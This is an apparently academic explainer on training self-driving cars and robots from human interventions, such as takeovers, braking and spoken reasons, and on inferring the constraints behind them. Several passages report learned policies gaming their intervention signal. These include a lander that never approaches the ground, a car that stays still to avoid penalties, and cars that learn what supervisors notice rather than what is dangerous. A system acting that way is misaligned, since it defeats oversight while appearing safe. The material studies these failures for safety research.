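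The first test of the procedure used a simulated robot delivering packages on a campus. The robot's model included the traffic at crosswalks and whether doors were open. The simulated human also considered the visibility at crosswalks, the size of doors and whether they had to be pushed or pulled, and gave a random response 5% of the time. When the destinations varied, the robot found the missing features and chose the right level of autonomy in nearly 100% of states. It also ignored decoys, such as a door colour that matched door size throughout one building. But when the robot repeated a single trip, it never identified visibility as a missing feature, because it used only one crosswalk and the visibility there never changed. A test car that drives the same loop every day could have the same problem.

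In the 2022 driving tests, the planner for the town map already accounted for blocked views, but not for features such as the weather, darkness and vehicles behind the car. One simulated supervisor took over in difficult conditions, such as when the car tried to overtake in snow. Another took over when the car was holding up traffic. With refinement, the system reached the right level of autonomy in every state it visited, and it added only features the simulated supervisors used. In the second test, the car had to pass a parked truck without a view of oncoming traffic, and one of the three supervisors was in a hurry. The system chose the right level in all or nearly all visited states after fewer than 50 responses. Without refinement, it handed control to the human in many situations it could have handled.

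These results show that the procedure can pick the right features from a list. But all the supervisors were computer programs, and every feature they used was on the list, so the tests don't show how often a real car's list would contain what a human supervisor reacted to.

A feature can also predict interventions without being related to danger. Basich and colleagues give the example of a car waiting safely behind an obstruction, where the supervisor takes over because of social pressure from the drivers behind. Recording the vehicles behind makes the supervisor easier to predict but doesn't show that waiting is dangerous, so engineers should look at each new feature before letting the software use it to infer a safety constraint.

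### When none of the candidate constraints fits

Software that compares hypotheses always finds a best one, even if all of them are wrong. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues raised this problem in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), using a robot arm that people corrected by hand. Their robot also estimates how well any of its hypotheses explains a correction, and learns less from the correction if none does. At the junction, this would protect the car from learning the wrong lesson, but it still wouldn't learn what the human reacted to.

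A different approach is to start with every constraint that the software can express and delete those that each correction contradicts. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, developed a method of this kind that limits how many corrections it can need. MPC stands for model predictive control, in which a robot plans a short way ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. The constraint is a weighted sum of features,

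$$g_\theta(\xi)=\phi_0(\xi)+\theta_1\phi_1(\xi)+\dots+\theta_r\phi_r(\xi)\le 0,$$

where $\xi$ is the planned path, the $\phi$ are features of it, and the weights $\theta$ are unknown. Directional corrections, such as a tap on the brake, are enough. The method assumes that corrections on average improve the plan by the human's own standard. This standard combines the known cost of the task, $J$, with a penalty that grows as the plan gets closer to violating the constraint:

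$$B(\xi,\theta)=J(\xi)-\gamma\ln\left(-g_\theta(\xi)\right).$$

It also assumes that people correct the robot while its plan still satisfies their constraint. A correction in direction $a$ therefore leaves only the weights for which

$$\langle a,\nabla B(\xi,\theta)\rangle\le 0\quad\text{and}\quad g_\theta(\xi)<0.$$

The gradient $\nabla B$ points in the direction in which $B$ rises fastest, so the first condition keeps the weights under which the correction did not make the plan worse.

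For its next attempt, the robot uses the weights at the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the remaining set. Each new correction cuts through that centre, so it removes at least $1/r$ of the remaining volume, whatever its direction. If the right weights were in the initial set $\Theta_0$, the robot finds them within

$$K=\left\lceil\frac{\ln\left(\tau_r\rho^r/\mathrm{Vol}(\Theta_0)\right)}{\ln(1-1/r)}\right\rceil$$

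corrections, where $\rho$ is the error the designers will accept in the weights and $\tau_r$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $r$ dimensions.

Xie and colleagues tried the method on a simulated pendulum with two unknown weights, each between −6 and 2, and a tolerance of 0.02. The formula gives a limit of 16 corrections (they report 17.28, which omits the factor $\tau_r$). The method needed about 12 on average, compared with 240 for an alternative that also used the size of each correction. With the same ranges and tolerance, the limit rises to 189 for six features and 560 for ten, so including every feature that might matter could take a lot of the supervisor's time.

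Xie and colleagues prove that if the right weights lie outside the initial range, the remaining set shrinks towards the edge of that range. They tested this by allowing only weights between −1 and 0.8 when one of the true weights was 1. The estimate moved towards the edge, and the software stopped after seven corrections. A designer who gets this warning can widen the range and try again.

A missing feature may not trigger the warning. Suppose the car is learning a single speed limit for green lights, somewhere between 10 and 70 km/h, but the supervisor wants 30 at blocked corners and 50 at open ones. With one unknown, the method repeatedly halves the range. The car tries 40 at a blocked corner and the supervisor brakes, which lowers the upper bound to 40. It tries 25 at an open corner and the supervisor accelerates, which raises the lower bound to 25. The supervisor accelerates again when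 the car tries 32.5 at an open corner, then brakes when it tries 36 at a blocked one. The remaining range is 32.5 to 36, far from either edge of the original range. The software would soon settle on a speed that is too fast for blocked corners and too slow for open ones. It could detect the problem by comparing corrections from situations that look the same in its records, as iterative refinement does.

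The assumption about timing also causes a problem at the junction. If the car's plan extends to the corner, the supervisor brakes because the plan already violates their constraint. The second condition would then delete that constraint. The designers could avoid this by applying the constraint only to the next moment, for example as a maximum speed at each distance from a blocked corner.

Fifteen people tested the method on robots. In two simulated games, where they guided a drone through a gate and a robot arm through a slot, 89.3% of attempts succeeded, with about 16 corrections in each successful one. With a real arm that had to pour water while moving, 84% succeeded, with about seven corrections. Mistaken corrections were the main cause of failure, since each cut is permanent. The drone also learned only the top edge of the gate, because its targets were all above the gate and people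 rarely had to correct it near the bottom.

### Asking for the reason

A supervisor who says "I slowed because I couldn't see" tells the developers which feature to look for. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines a driver's physical correction with a spoken comment. It learns the weights of a reward instead of a constraint, but the same ambiguity arises. A driver who steers away from a traffic cone may also leave the centre of the lane, and software that learns from the steering alone may treat the correction as a dislike of the lane's centre.

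A language model, GPT-4o in the driving experiments, receives the comment together with $\Delta\Phi_i$, the change that the correction made to each feature $i$. It first marks each feature as relevant or irrelevant. In a second step, it proposes a change $\mu_i$ to each feature's weight and states how confident it is. The software then updates each weight by

$$\theta_i\leftarrow\theta_i+\frac{\sigma_i^2\,\Delta\Phi_i+\mu_i}{\Lambda_i\sigma_i^2+1}.$$

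Here $\sigma_i^2$ is small when the language model is confident. $\Lambda_i$ is very large for features the language model marked as irrelevant, which keeps their weights almost fixed.

Suppose a relevant feature changed by 0.3, $\Lambda_i$ is 1, and the language model proposes raising the weight by 1.5. If the model's confidence is 0.9, the weight rises by about 1.5. If its confidence is 0.2, the weight rises by about 0.4, close to the 0.3 that the physical correction alone would give.

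In a driving simulator, a simulated person tried to teach the car to stay away from traffic cones. The table gives the error in the learned weights after four corrections.

| Scene | Corrections only | Corrections and language | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cone | 0.69 | 0.21 | 70% |
| Cone and puddle | 0.59 | 0.08 | 87% |
| Cone, puddle and car | 0.45 | 0.35 | 23% |
| Several cones, puddles and cars | 0.32 | 0.21 | 35% |

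The error reduction of more than 70% that Abi Nader and colleagues advertise occurred only in the two simpler scenes. Even vague comments helped. Averaged over the scenes, the error was 0.51 without language, 0.28 with "Be careful" and 0.17 with "Steer clear of the cone".

Fifteen people then taught the simulated car using a steering wheel, pedals and a microphone. The combined method produced significantly smaller errors than corrections alone (p = 0.040) or language alone (p = 0.015). Participants preferred it to both and found it more understandable than corrections alone, though not significantly easier to use. However, each participant had first watched the behaviour they were supposed to teach, so the study provides little evidence about whether people can explain their own interventions, as a supervisor at a hidden junction would have to.

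QuickLAP also relies on a fixed list of features. For driving, these were speed, lane position, leaving the road, and the distances from cones, cars and puddles. If the supervisor said "I slowed because I couldn't see", the language model would probably interpret the sentence correctly, but it could only select features from this list. It might well select speed, and the car would learn to drive more slowly everywhere. If it marked every feature as irrelevant, the car would learn almost nothing, but that result, together with firm braking and a clear explanation, would suggest to the developers that the list is incomplete.

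Adding visibility alone to the list might not help, because QuickLAP limits the change proposed by the language model to five times the change in the feature, and braking hardly changes how much of the side street is in view. A better feature would combine visibility with speed, for example by measuring how far the car exceeds the highest speed from which it could stop for someone who steps out.

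People can sometimes supply the missing information in words. In *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*, Santos, Li and colleagues (2025) let people tell an indoor robot to keep off an expensive rug or out of an area behind caution tape. The robot's map may show both as free floor. A vision-language model, which connects words with images, finds the place in the camera picture, and the software adds it to the forbidden area and recalculates the safe set. This works for things that a camera can pick out, but a blocked view depends on the positions of the car, the truck and the side street, so engineers would have to calculate it from the map and the sensor readings.

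### Incomplete and mistaken reasons

A supervisor who brakes and says "I couldn't see" hasn't specified what they couldn't see or how slowly they wanted to go. The braking provides some of that detail, but many combinations of speed and visibility would still fit it. People also give instructions instead of reasons. Participants in the QuickLAP study often said things like "move to the right lane", which didn't correspond to any of the features. The software then relied more on the steering and pedals.

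The explanation may also come too late to help at the junction where the supervisor gave it. Recording the comment, transcribing it and querying the language model twice took about three to six seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 40 to 80 metres. Abi Nader and colleagues expect faster models could reduce this to under a second. The delay is harmless, though, for a constraint that should apply all over town.

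A mistaken reason is more serious. Suppose the supervisor says the light was about to change, when in fact the hidden side street made them uneasy. The language model would mark the signal as relevant and visibility as irrelevant, so the car could no longer learn about visibility from the braking. A definite statement would also make the language model more confident, and the software would give its judgment more weight.

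An obvious contradiction between what a person says and does is easier to catch than a false but plausible reason, which may fit everything about a single intervention. When one participant told the car to "stay away" from an obstacle while steering towards it by mistake, QuickLAP avoided learning the wrong preference. Abi Nader and colleagues have not measured how reliably it does this, and they assume that the language model's confidence is reasonably accurate.

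Developers could catch a mistaken spoken reason by testing it against later interventions. The supervisor's braking should depend on how long the light had been green if they were worried about the light, and on how much of the street was visible if the hidden street was the cause. Iterative refinement could compare the two features on its test set. Developers would need sensor recordings of every approach, including those where the supervisor did nothing, so that they could calculate a feature nobody had thought of at the time.

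## Learning to drive directly from takeovers

Most of the methods described so far try to infer what the supervisor objected to, so that a planner can take it into account. Developers can instead use the interventions to change the policy itself. The policy is usually a neural network that turns sensor readings into steering, braking and acceleration, and nobody has to state a constraint. Takeovers are especially useful for this, because they include the human's own driving.

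These methods grew out of imitation learning, in which software learns to act as a person did in the same situation. In behavioural cloning, its basic form, developers record a person driving and train the network to predict the person's action in each recorded state. As mentioned earlier, a careful driver's recordings do not cover all the situations a machine gets into. If the car once fails to slow down for the parked truck, the network has no example of what to do 20 metres from the corner at 50 km/h.

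Suppose the network makes a mistake with probability 0.001 at each step and the car never recovers. The car then spends about 5 steps off course on average in a drive of 100 steps, and about 19 in a drive of 200, so doubling the length of the drive nearly quadruples the time off course. If the car recovered from each mistake within a step or two, the time off course would only double.

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, therefore trains the network on the car's own mistakes. The car drives, a person supplies the right action for every state it reaches, and the developers add these labels to the data and retrain the network. According to *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021), the human data needed then grows in proportion to the length of the drive instead of with its square. But people find it hard to supply good labels for a car that doesn't respond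 to their input.

### Copying the takeover

Some versions of DAgger use a weighted coin toss at every step to decide whether the car carries out the human's action or the network's. The human feels this as a lag and tends to overcorrect. *HG-DAgger* (human-gated DAgger; Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) lets the human decide when to take over instead. When the car gets into trouble, the human drives it back to safety without interruption and then returns control. The software records the human's actions during the takeover, adds them to the training data and retrains the network.

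The test road had two lanes in the same direction, with a stationary car about every 30 metres, and the learner had to weave between the cars. Its network received seven numbers, including its speed, its distance from the edges of the lane and the distance to the next obstacle in each lane. In the test on a real car, supplied by the carmaker SAIC, the obstacles were simulated. Behavioural cloning led to one collision and six road departures, DAgger to one of each, and HG-DAgger to neither. But the published rates imply that each method was tested over only about a kilometre. A car that averaged three collisions per kilometre would still have a 5% chance of driving one kilometre without any. Kelly and colleagues treat the result as a reason for further tests.

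HG-DAgger also produces a warning signal. It trains several networks on the same data and measures how much their outputs disagree, which Kelly and colleagues call doubt. The software records the doubt each time the human takes over and sets a threshold at the average of the last quarter of these values. In simulation, cars that started in situations above the threshold had 12 times as many collisions per metre as cars that started below it.

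This signal would probably not help at the truck. Doubt is high in situations that are rare in the data, and a green light is one of the most common situations in a city. If none of the networks receives information about the side street, they will all output 50 km/h.

Another criticism of HG-DAgger is that copying recoveries doesn't teach the car to avoid needing them. Spencer and colleagues prove that a policy can imitate the recoveries perfectly and still do arbitrarily badly at avoiding the situations that require them. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies this will brake hard at the last moment instead of avoiding the situation, as it should.

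The criticism is weaker in the truck example, because the supervisor acted early. If they braked 40 metres away, drove past at 25 km/h and handed back control, the recording contains the whole manoeuvre, done correctly. Copying therefore suits proactive takeovers much better than last-second ones. Copying can still make the car too cautious, because HG-DAgger discards every approach on which the supervisor did nothing. The new data would contain examples of braking at green lights and none of driving through them, so only the original demonstrations would keep the car from braking at open junctions too.

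### Learning from silence as well

Expert Intervention Learning, or EIL, uses the discarded part of the drive. Spencer and colleagues assume that the human considers some combinations of state and action good enough, leaves the car alone while it stays among them, and takes over as soon as it doesn't. The software learns a score $Q(s,a)$, which is higher for worse actions, and the car always chooses the action with the lowest score. Each drive puts three kinds of limit on the scores:

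$$\begin{aligned}
Q(s,a)&\le B &&\text{while the human lets the car drive,}\\
Q(s,a)&> B &&\text{shortly before a takeover,}\\
Q(s,a_h)&<Q(s,a') &&\text{during a takeover.}
\end{aligned}$$

Here $B$ is a fixed threshold, $a_h$ is what the human did, and $a'$ is any other action. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the total amount by which they break these limits. HG-DAgger uses only the third limit. The software can learn from a human who presses a stop button and never drives by using only the first two.

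Spencer and colleagues tested EIL on a one-tenth-scale car that had to take a sharp right turn indoors. The table shows how much data each method needed before the car reliably avoided collisions, and how the car drove at the end of training.

| | Human-controlled samples | All samples | Jerkiness of steering | Average distance from obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.40 m |
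| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.44 m |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.68 m |

The 311 samples amount to about a minute of human driving. Behavioural cloning had still not learned to avoid collisions after 1,680 samples. HG-DAgger needed less data than EIL, but its car weaved from side to side because it had learned mostly from abrupt recoveries. A minute was enough partly because the score was a weighted sum of four features and a constant, which left the software only five numbers to learn, and because the car chose from a fixed list of 64 short manoeuvres.

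The developers must decide how far back from a takeover the bad stretch begins. Spencer and colleagues used the last 15 steps, about 3 metres, because their car planned that far ahead. At the parked truck, any such window would label the clear road before the 40-metre point as bad instead of the corner. The human's driving past the truck partly makes up for this, since the third limit favours slow driving all the way to the corner.

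It also helps when drivers don't take over at open junctions, because this marks 50 km/h there as good enough. But this works only if the software can tell the junctions apart. Otherwise the same state and action would have to score both above and below $B$, which is impossible.

### Treating an intervention as a penalty

Reinforcement learning can use an intervention as a negative reward and leave the car to find out by trial and error how to avoid it. Saunders and colleagues' penalties for blocked moves in Atari games were an early example. The method can offer a safety guarantee if the interventions follow a known rule. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, used an automatic rule in place of a human. The rule has a backup policy $\mu$, such as braking to a halt, and an estimate $\bar Q(s,a)$ of the chance of ending up in an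 unsafe state if the car takes action $a$ now and follows the backup policy afterwards. It intervenes when

$$\bar Q(s,a)-\bar Q(s,\mu)>\eta,$$

that is, when the car's action is riskier than switching to the backup policy at once by more than a small threshold $\eta$. The backup policy then takes over. In the training data, the drive ends at that point with a reward of −1.

Using the difference between the two risks, rather than the first alone, avoids useless interventions. If the car is already in a situation where the backup policy can't help, the rule doesn't trigger one.

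Provided the risk estimate errs only on the side of caution, the finished policy satisfies

$$\bar V(\hat\pi)\le\bar Q(\mu)+\frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}+\varepsilon$$

even after the developers remove the rule. The left side is the policy's chance of ending up in an unsafe state, with later dangers counting for less. On the right are the estimated risk of following the backup policy from the start, an allowance for the threshold, and $\varepsilon$, the amount by which training fell short of the best possible result. Suppose the backup policy has a risk of 0.1%, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and $\eta$ is one in 100,000. The policy's risk is then at most 0.2% plus $\varepsilon$. The price is that the car can't learn any manoeuvre the rule would interrupt, however good it is.

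A human supervisor provides no such guarantee. Wagener and colleagues assume that the developers know which states are unsafe, and their method needs a risk estimate for every action. A supervisor who presses the brake provides neither. The automatic rule also might not brake when the supervisor does. Holding 50 km/h for another step near the truck might raise the chance of a collision by one in a million, which is well below the threshold in the example, so the rule would let the car continue.

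RLIF (reinforcement learning via intervention feedback) drops these requirements and loses the guarantee. It assigns a reward of −1 to the step before an intervention and 0 to every other step. Training passes the penalty back to earlier steps, reducing it by the discount factor each time. With $\gamma=0.99$ and steps of 0.3 seconds, a state three seconds before the braking has a value of about −0.9. This gives the car an incentive to change its behavior well before the supervisor's usual braking point, even though nobody demonstrated how.

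The human's own driving can be poor, as long as the human tends to step in at the right times. Luo and colleagues simulated supervisors who usually intervene when

$$Q^{\text{ref}}(s,\pi_{\text{exp}}(s))>Q^{\text{ref}}(s,\pi(s))+\delta,$$

where $\pi_{\text{exp}}$ is how the supervisor would act, $\pi$ is the learner's policy, $\delta$ is the amount of bad behaviour the supervisor tolerates, and $Q^{\text{ref}}$ is the supervisor's judgement of how good each action is. This allows for someone who can recognise bad driving but can't drive well.

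In a simulated walking task, one supervisor walked only about 20% as well as a good program. On a scale where 100 is good, the learner scored 12 with HG-DAgger and 103 with RLIF. RLIF scored only 19 when the interventions came at random moments, which shows that it had been learning from their timing. Luo and colleagues also had a person supervise a real robot arm. The arm learned to fit a peg into a tight hole within 20 minutes and succeeded every time, and it learned to unfold a cloth with 95% success. They did not test RLIF on driving.

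At the truck, RLIF could correct a wrong first guess, because it would receive another penalty each time the supervisor braked. After enough approaches, it would find a way past the truck that the supervisor accepts without intervening. But RLIF gives no reward for arriving, so a car that never moved would get the highest possible total reward, zero.

Pronovost and colleagues, whose lunar lander learned to avoid interventions by never going near the ground, show that this problem is built into the objective. Once the car has stopped causing interventions, RLIF prefers whichever remaining policy is the most random. Their alternative, residual intervention fine-tuning (RIFT), prefers the one closest to how the car drove before, $\pi_0$. For a single decision, it chooses each action with probability

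$$\pi(a\mid s)\propto\pi_0(a\mid s)\,e^{-\phi(s,a)/\omega},$$

where $\phi$ is the chance of an intervention and $\omega$ determines how strongly the old policy counts. Suppose that, before training, the car holds its speed at the truck 90% of the time, slows down 9% of the time and stops for good 1% of the time, and that the supervisor always objects to the first. With $\omega=0.1$, RIFT almost never holds its speed, slows down about 90% of the time and stops about 10% of the time. RLIF would divide its choices equally between slowing and stopping.

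In simulated control tasks with computer programs as supervisors, RIFT improved on the original policy across many kinds of intervention, while RLIF did well only when the interventions were very informative. Varying $\omega$ by a factor of ten or more had little effect on RIFT's success. However, RIFT is limited by the policy it starts from. When Pronovost and colleagues started from a policy that had learned only to avoid interventions and succeeded nearly half the time, RIFT hardly changed the success rate.

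### Carrying the lesson forward

When a supervisor brakes early, the recordings don't include the states that worried them. Two methods from a group at the University of California, Los Angeles, try to apply what is learned from each intervention beyond the moment when it happened.

The older method is proxy value propagation (PVP). When a human takes over, the software assigns a value of 1 to the human's action and −1 to the action the car would have taken. It then uses the rest of the recorded drive to spread these values to other states, with the same backward calculation as in ordinary reinforcement learning but no reward for the task. The values spread to states the car has visited, but not to those the human kept it from reaching.

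Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, use a forecast to cover those as well. Once a second, the software calculates where the car would be at each of the next ten steps if it kept repeating its current action, and draws the path on the supervisor's screen. If the supervisor steps in, the software assumes that they would also prefer their action to the car's in each of the next $L$ forecast states. It trains the network to reduce the preference loss

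$$-\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\log\pi(a_h\mid\tilde s)-\beta\log\pi(a_n\mid\tilde s)\bigr),$$

where $\tilde s$ is a forecast state, $a_h$ is the human's action, $a_n$ is the car's, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the human's action becomes more probable relative to the car's. If braking and holding speed are the only options and $\beta$ is 0.1, raising the probability of braking from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers the loss from 0.81 to 0.59. A second loss trains the network to copy the human during takeovers.

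A longer horizon $L$ covers more of the dangerous states, but the human's action is less likely to suit those states. Someone who steers left to avoid a parked car would not keep steering left for two seconds. Cai and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between the human's performance and the car's, with one term that shrinks and another that grows as $L$ increases. In their driving tests, $L=4$ worked best.

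These tests used MetaDrive, a driving simulator, where the car had to reach its destination through heavy traffic. A person supervised the car with a gamepad for 10,000 steps, which took 12 minutes with the new method. The car then drove alone on roads it had not trained on.

| Method | Steps driven by the human | Trips completed |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive preference learning | 2,900 | 76% |
| PVP | 4,900 | 46% |
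| EIL | 6,900 | 1% |
| Behavioural cloning | 20,000 | 0% |
| Human driver | – | 95% |

The preference loss accounts for much of the improvement. With a computer program as the supervisor, the full method completed 81% of trips, while the version that only copied takeovers completed 42%. EIL did surprisingly poorly after its success with the model car, but in that experiment its score had only five weights and the car chose from 64 ready-made manoeuvres. In MetaDrive, the network receives 259 numbers and can choose any combination of steering and acceleration. Even the best method failed on about a quarter of trips.

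The parked truck is a harder case than those the forecast was designed for. Four steps last 0.4 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels less than 6 metres. Braking 40 metres from the junction would therefore teach the car only about the stretch between 40 and 34 metres, and even the full one-second forecast ends 26 metres from the junction. Reaching the junction would take almost 30 steps. A horizon that long might work here, because braking remains better than holding 50 km/h until the car reaches the junction, whereas a steering correction soon becomes wrong. The best horizon probably depends on the kind of danger.

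The forecast could also miss a collision outside the simulator, where Cai and colleagues would calculate only the car's own motion and assume that everyone else stands still. That assumption made little difference in their tests. At the truck, however, the forecast path would look clear, and the screen would show it in green. A supervisor who relied on the forecast might be less likely to brake.

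### From camera images

The strongest argument for learning a policy directly is that the network can take camera images as input, so nobody has to decide in advance which features matter. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, combined PVP with imitation of the human's actions and trained real robots from scratch. In one task, a robot had to travel along a 20-metre corridor without hitting obstacles or people, using only colour and depth images. Training took 2,000 steps, or about seven minutes of supervision. In 20 trials of each kind, the robot avoided stationary obstacles 85% of the time and a walking person 90% of the time. A robot trained by behavioural cloning on a similar amount of human data succeeded 50% and 45% of the time.

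In another test, a person who had been out of view suddenly stepped in front of the robot. It stopped in all 20 trials, compared with 60% for behavioural cloning. The test resembles the situation at the truck, except that the robot only had to stop as soon as it saw the person. Peng and colleagues did not test whether it slowed down where someone might step out. Unlike a delivery robot in a corridor, a car at 50 km/h can't usually stop in time if it starts braking only when the person appears.

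Some researchers have applied the same ideas to complete driving systems. In *TakeAD*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), four of whom work for a subsidiary of the Chinese carmaker Chang'an, retrained an end-to-end model, a single network that takes in camera images and produces a planned path and control commands. They note that self-driving cars on real roads systematically record takeovers, but that academic researchers have had little chance to study how to use them because no open data exists. They therefore created their own data in CARLA, a driving simulator.

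While the model drove, a second program took over for two seconds whenever it predicted a collision or its steering differed too much from the model's. The researchers first trained the model to copy these takeovers. They then used preference learning to make the program's actions more probable than the model's own, and repeated the process several times. The model's driving score on Bench2Drive, a set of simulated tests, was 12.5% higher than that of the previous best method.

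This program is a poor substitute for a supervisor at a hidden junction because it gets the position of every road user directly from the simulator. If the side street is empty, it predicts no collision and lets the model drive past the truck at full speed. If a cyclist is coming, it takes over, although the model's cameras show the same truck in both cases. The model can at best learn how often someone is coming, and on most approaches the lack of a takeover would count as evidence that 50 km/h is acceptable. Developers who want simulated takeovers to teach caution would have to withhold the positions of road users behind the truck from the program.

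Research on robot arms is also moving towards automatic supervisors. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained software to decide when a robot arm should act on its own and when one of two automatic helpers should take over. Over five tasks, such as inserting a USB plug and folding a towel, the human intervention rate fell to 0.8%, compared with 54% for a method that relied on a human operator, and the success rate rose from 84% to 90%. The software learns from whether the task succeeds, and success is easy to check when the task is inserting a plug. But driving fast past an empty side street would also count as a success, so this training would not teach a car to slow down there.

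### A junction the car has never seen

Suppose the supervisor has taken over at several parked trucks, and the retrained car comes to a green light where a hedge hides the side street. If the network treats the hedge like the trucks, a car trained with HG-DAgger would brake about 40 metres away and pass at roughly the speed the supervisor chose, and one trained with EIL would do much the same. With RLIF, the car might slow down in a way no human had demonstrated, or take another street, while RIFT would keep it closer to its normal driving. With predictive preference learning, the car would start to brake, but the method's forecasts provide no direct training for the last 34 metres.

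If the network treats the hedge as ordinary roadside plants, each of these cars is likely to drive in at 50 km/h. The choice of method then matters less than whether the network has learned to associate the takeovers with the blocked view.

Critics can also argue that training a car to avoid takeovers teaches it what supervisors notice, which is not the same as what is dangerous. If supervisors never think to slow down for driveways hidden behind hedges, they won't take over when the car fails to slow down. EIL then counts the lack of a takeover as approval, and RLIF doesn't penalize the car. A policy trained this way may also drive with smaller margins than its supervisor would. In Spencer and colleagues' experiment, the human stayed 0.68 metres from obstacles on average, while the car that had learned to be good enough stayed only 0.40 metres away, though that was safe enough at the speed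 of a model car.

Much of this objection also applies to learned constraints, since they are inferred from the same interventions, which don't include the driveways. But an engineer who reads the constraint "slow down where a side street is hidden" may well think of driveways and add them. An engineer wouldn't get that idea from a neural network's weights, so the developers would have to think of driveways themselves and test the car there.

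However, the policy may learn to use information that the engineers left out. For example, a camera image shows how much of a side street is visible, and the network can in principle use this even if no one defined visibility as a feature. This helps with requirements that people can recognise but not easily quantify, such as how cautiously to drive past a crowd of children outside a school.

But an image of a truck at a corner also contains the truck's colour, its shadow and the shop behind it, and a few dozen takeovers may not be enough to show which details matter. Peng and colleagues saw signs of this problem with behavioural cloning. Their robot sometimes made unnecessary emergency stops, and they suspected that it had learned from irrelevant image details that change with the lighting. Learning from interventions reduced the problem because the operator could correct such mistakes as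 they appeared. Needless braking is easy for a supervisor to see and correct. But if the car slows for trucks and not for hedges, the supervisor won't see the mistake until the car reaches a hedge.

Developers can look for such mistakes in a simulator before the car makes them on the road. At one junction, they can block the view with a truck, a hedge, a billboard or a delivery van, then move each object back from the corner until the side street is in full view. A car that has learned the supervisor's requirement should slow down for all four objects, but only when they hide the street. If it slows only for the truck, or still slows when the truck hides nothing, it has learned to respond to trucks rather than to the blocked view. The developers can also keep the stopping-distance formula as a fixed cap on the policy's speed at blocked corners, but they would then need the measure of visibility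 that the cameras were supposed to make unnecessary.

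## Why the same interventions fit several constraints

Suppose the car can measure how much of the side street is visible, and its supervisor never misses a danger or brakes without cause. The car always drives at 50 km/h, and the supervisor brakes at every blocked corner and at no open one. A limit of 30 km/h at blocked corners fits this behaviour, but so does a limit of 45 km/h, and another thousand approaches at 50 km/h would not show which is right.

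A constraint is identifiable if enough evidence of the available kind would rule out all the alternatives. In this case, the developers could get better evidence by having the car approach at 40 km/h. But sometimes two constraints imply the same behaviour in every situation the software can observe, so more data of the same kind won't help distinguish them. The clearest results about this come from research on full demonstrations, in which an expert drives the whole trip.

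### Why would an expert give up time?

Scobee and Sastry call their method maximum likelihood constraint inference. It starts with a known reward and looks for the prohibitions that would make the expert's drives most probable. The method assumes that experts choose somewhat at random, but that the probability of a drive grows exponentially with its reward. If $R(\xi)$ is the total reward of a drive $\xi$, and $C$ is a set of forbidden state–action pairs, then

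$$P(\xi\mid C)=\frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)},\qquad Z(C)=\sum_{\xi'\text{ allowed by }C}e^{R(\xi')}$$

for every drive that $C$ allows, and zero for every other drive. Forbidding an attractive drive that nobody took makes $Z$ smaller, and so makes the drives that people did take more probable.

Suppose a driver can pass the parked truck at 50, 40, 30 or 20 km/h, with delays of 0, 0.5, 1.5 or 4 seconds respectively. The reward is the negative of the delay. In ten recorded drives, the driver always chooses 30 km/h.

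| Forbidden speeds | Chance of choosing 30 km/h | Chance of choosing it ten times |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 | 1 in 1.5 billion |
| 50 | 0.26 | 1 in 630,000 |
| 50 and 40 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| 50, 40 and 20 | 1 | 1 |

If nothing were forbidden, the recordings would be very unlikely. Forbidding 50 and 40 km/h makes them much more likely. Forbidding 20 km/h as well makes them more likely still, even though the driver has no safety reason to avoid that speed. In general, the likelihood of the recordings is highest when the software forbids everything the driver did not do.

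Scobee and Sastry therefore add one prohibition at a time, always choosing the one that rules out the largest share of the remaining expected driving, and stop when the next one would improve the fit by less than a threshold. They measure fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expected and the observed drives, which in this example is minus the natural logarithm of the middle column. Forbidding 20 km/h lowers the divergence by 0.08, so with the threshold of 0.1 from their experiments, the algorithm would stop before that step. If passing at 20 km/h delayed the car by 3.5 seconds instead of 4, the improvement would be 0.13 and the algorithm would forbid that speed too.

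The method worked reasonably well on recordings of 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. It found the obstacle, but missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and wrongly marked three others. It also needs clean data, because it assigns zero probability to any forbidden drive. A single recording of someone passing the truck at 50 km/h would prevent the software from forbidding that speed, no matter how many other drivers slowed down.

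### Replacing the list with a neural network

A list of forbidden states is practical for a grid of squares, but not for a car, whose speed and position vary continuously. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) replaced the list with a neural network $\zeta_\theta(s,a)$, which gives each state and action a score between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). The score of a whole drive is the product of the scores of its state-action pairs.

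Training alternates between two steps. First, reinforcement learning finds a policy that earns as much reward as it can under the current constraint. Then the software compares this policy's drives with the expert's and changes the network's weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\left[\nabla_\theta\log\zeta_\theta(\tau)\right]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}\left[\nabla_\theta\log\zeta_\theta(\tau)\right],$$

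where $\tau$ is a drive. This raises the scores of what the expert did and lowers the scores of what the policy did. Where the two behave alike, the terms cancel.

At the truck, a network that initially allowed everything would produce a policy that crosses at 50 km/h. The expert crosses at 30, so the score for 50 falls. The next policy might cross at 45, and the score for 45 falls too. The process ends when the policy also crosses at about 30. An extra training term pushes all scores towards 1 so that the network doesn't forbid more than necessary.

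Anwar and colleagues illustrate the idea with two bridges, the shorter of which has a lion on it. The software learns in a simulator that has no lion, but the expert takes the longer bridge, so the software can infer that it should avoid the shorter one without learning why. Similarly, a car could learn to slow down for the truck from recordings in which nobody came out of the side street.

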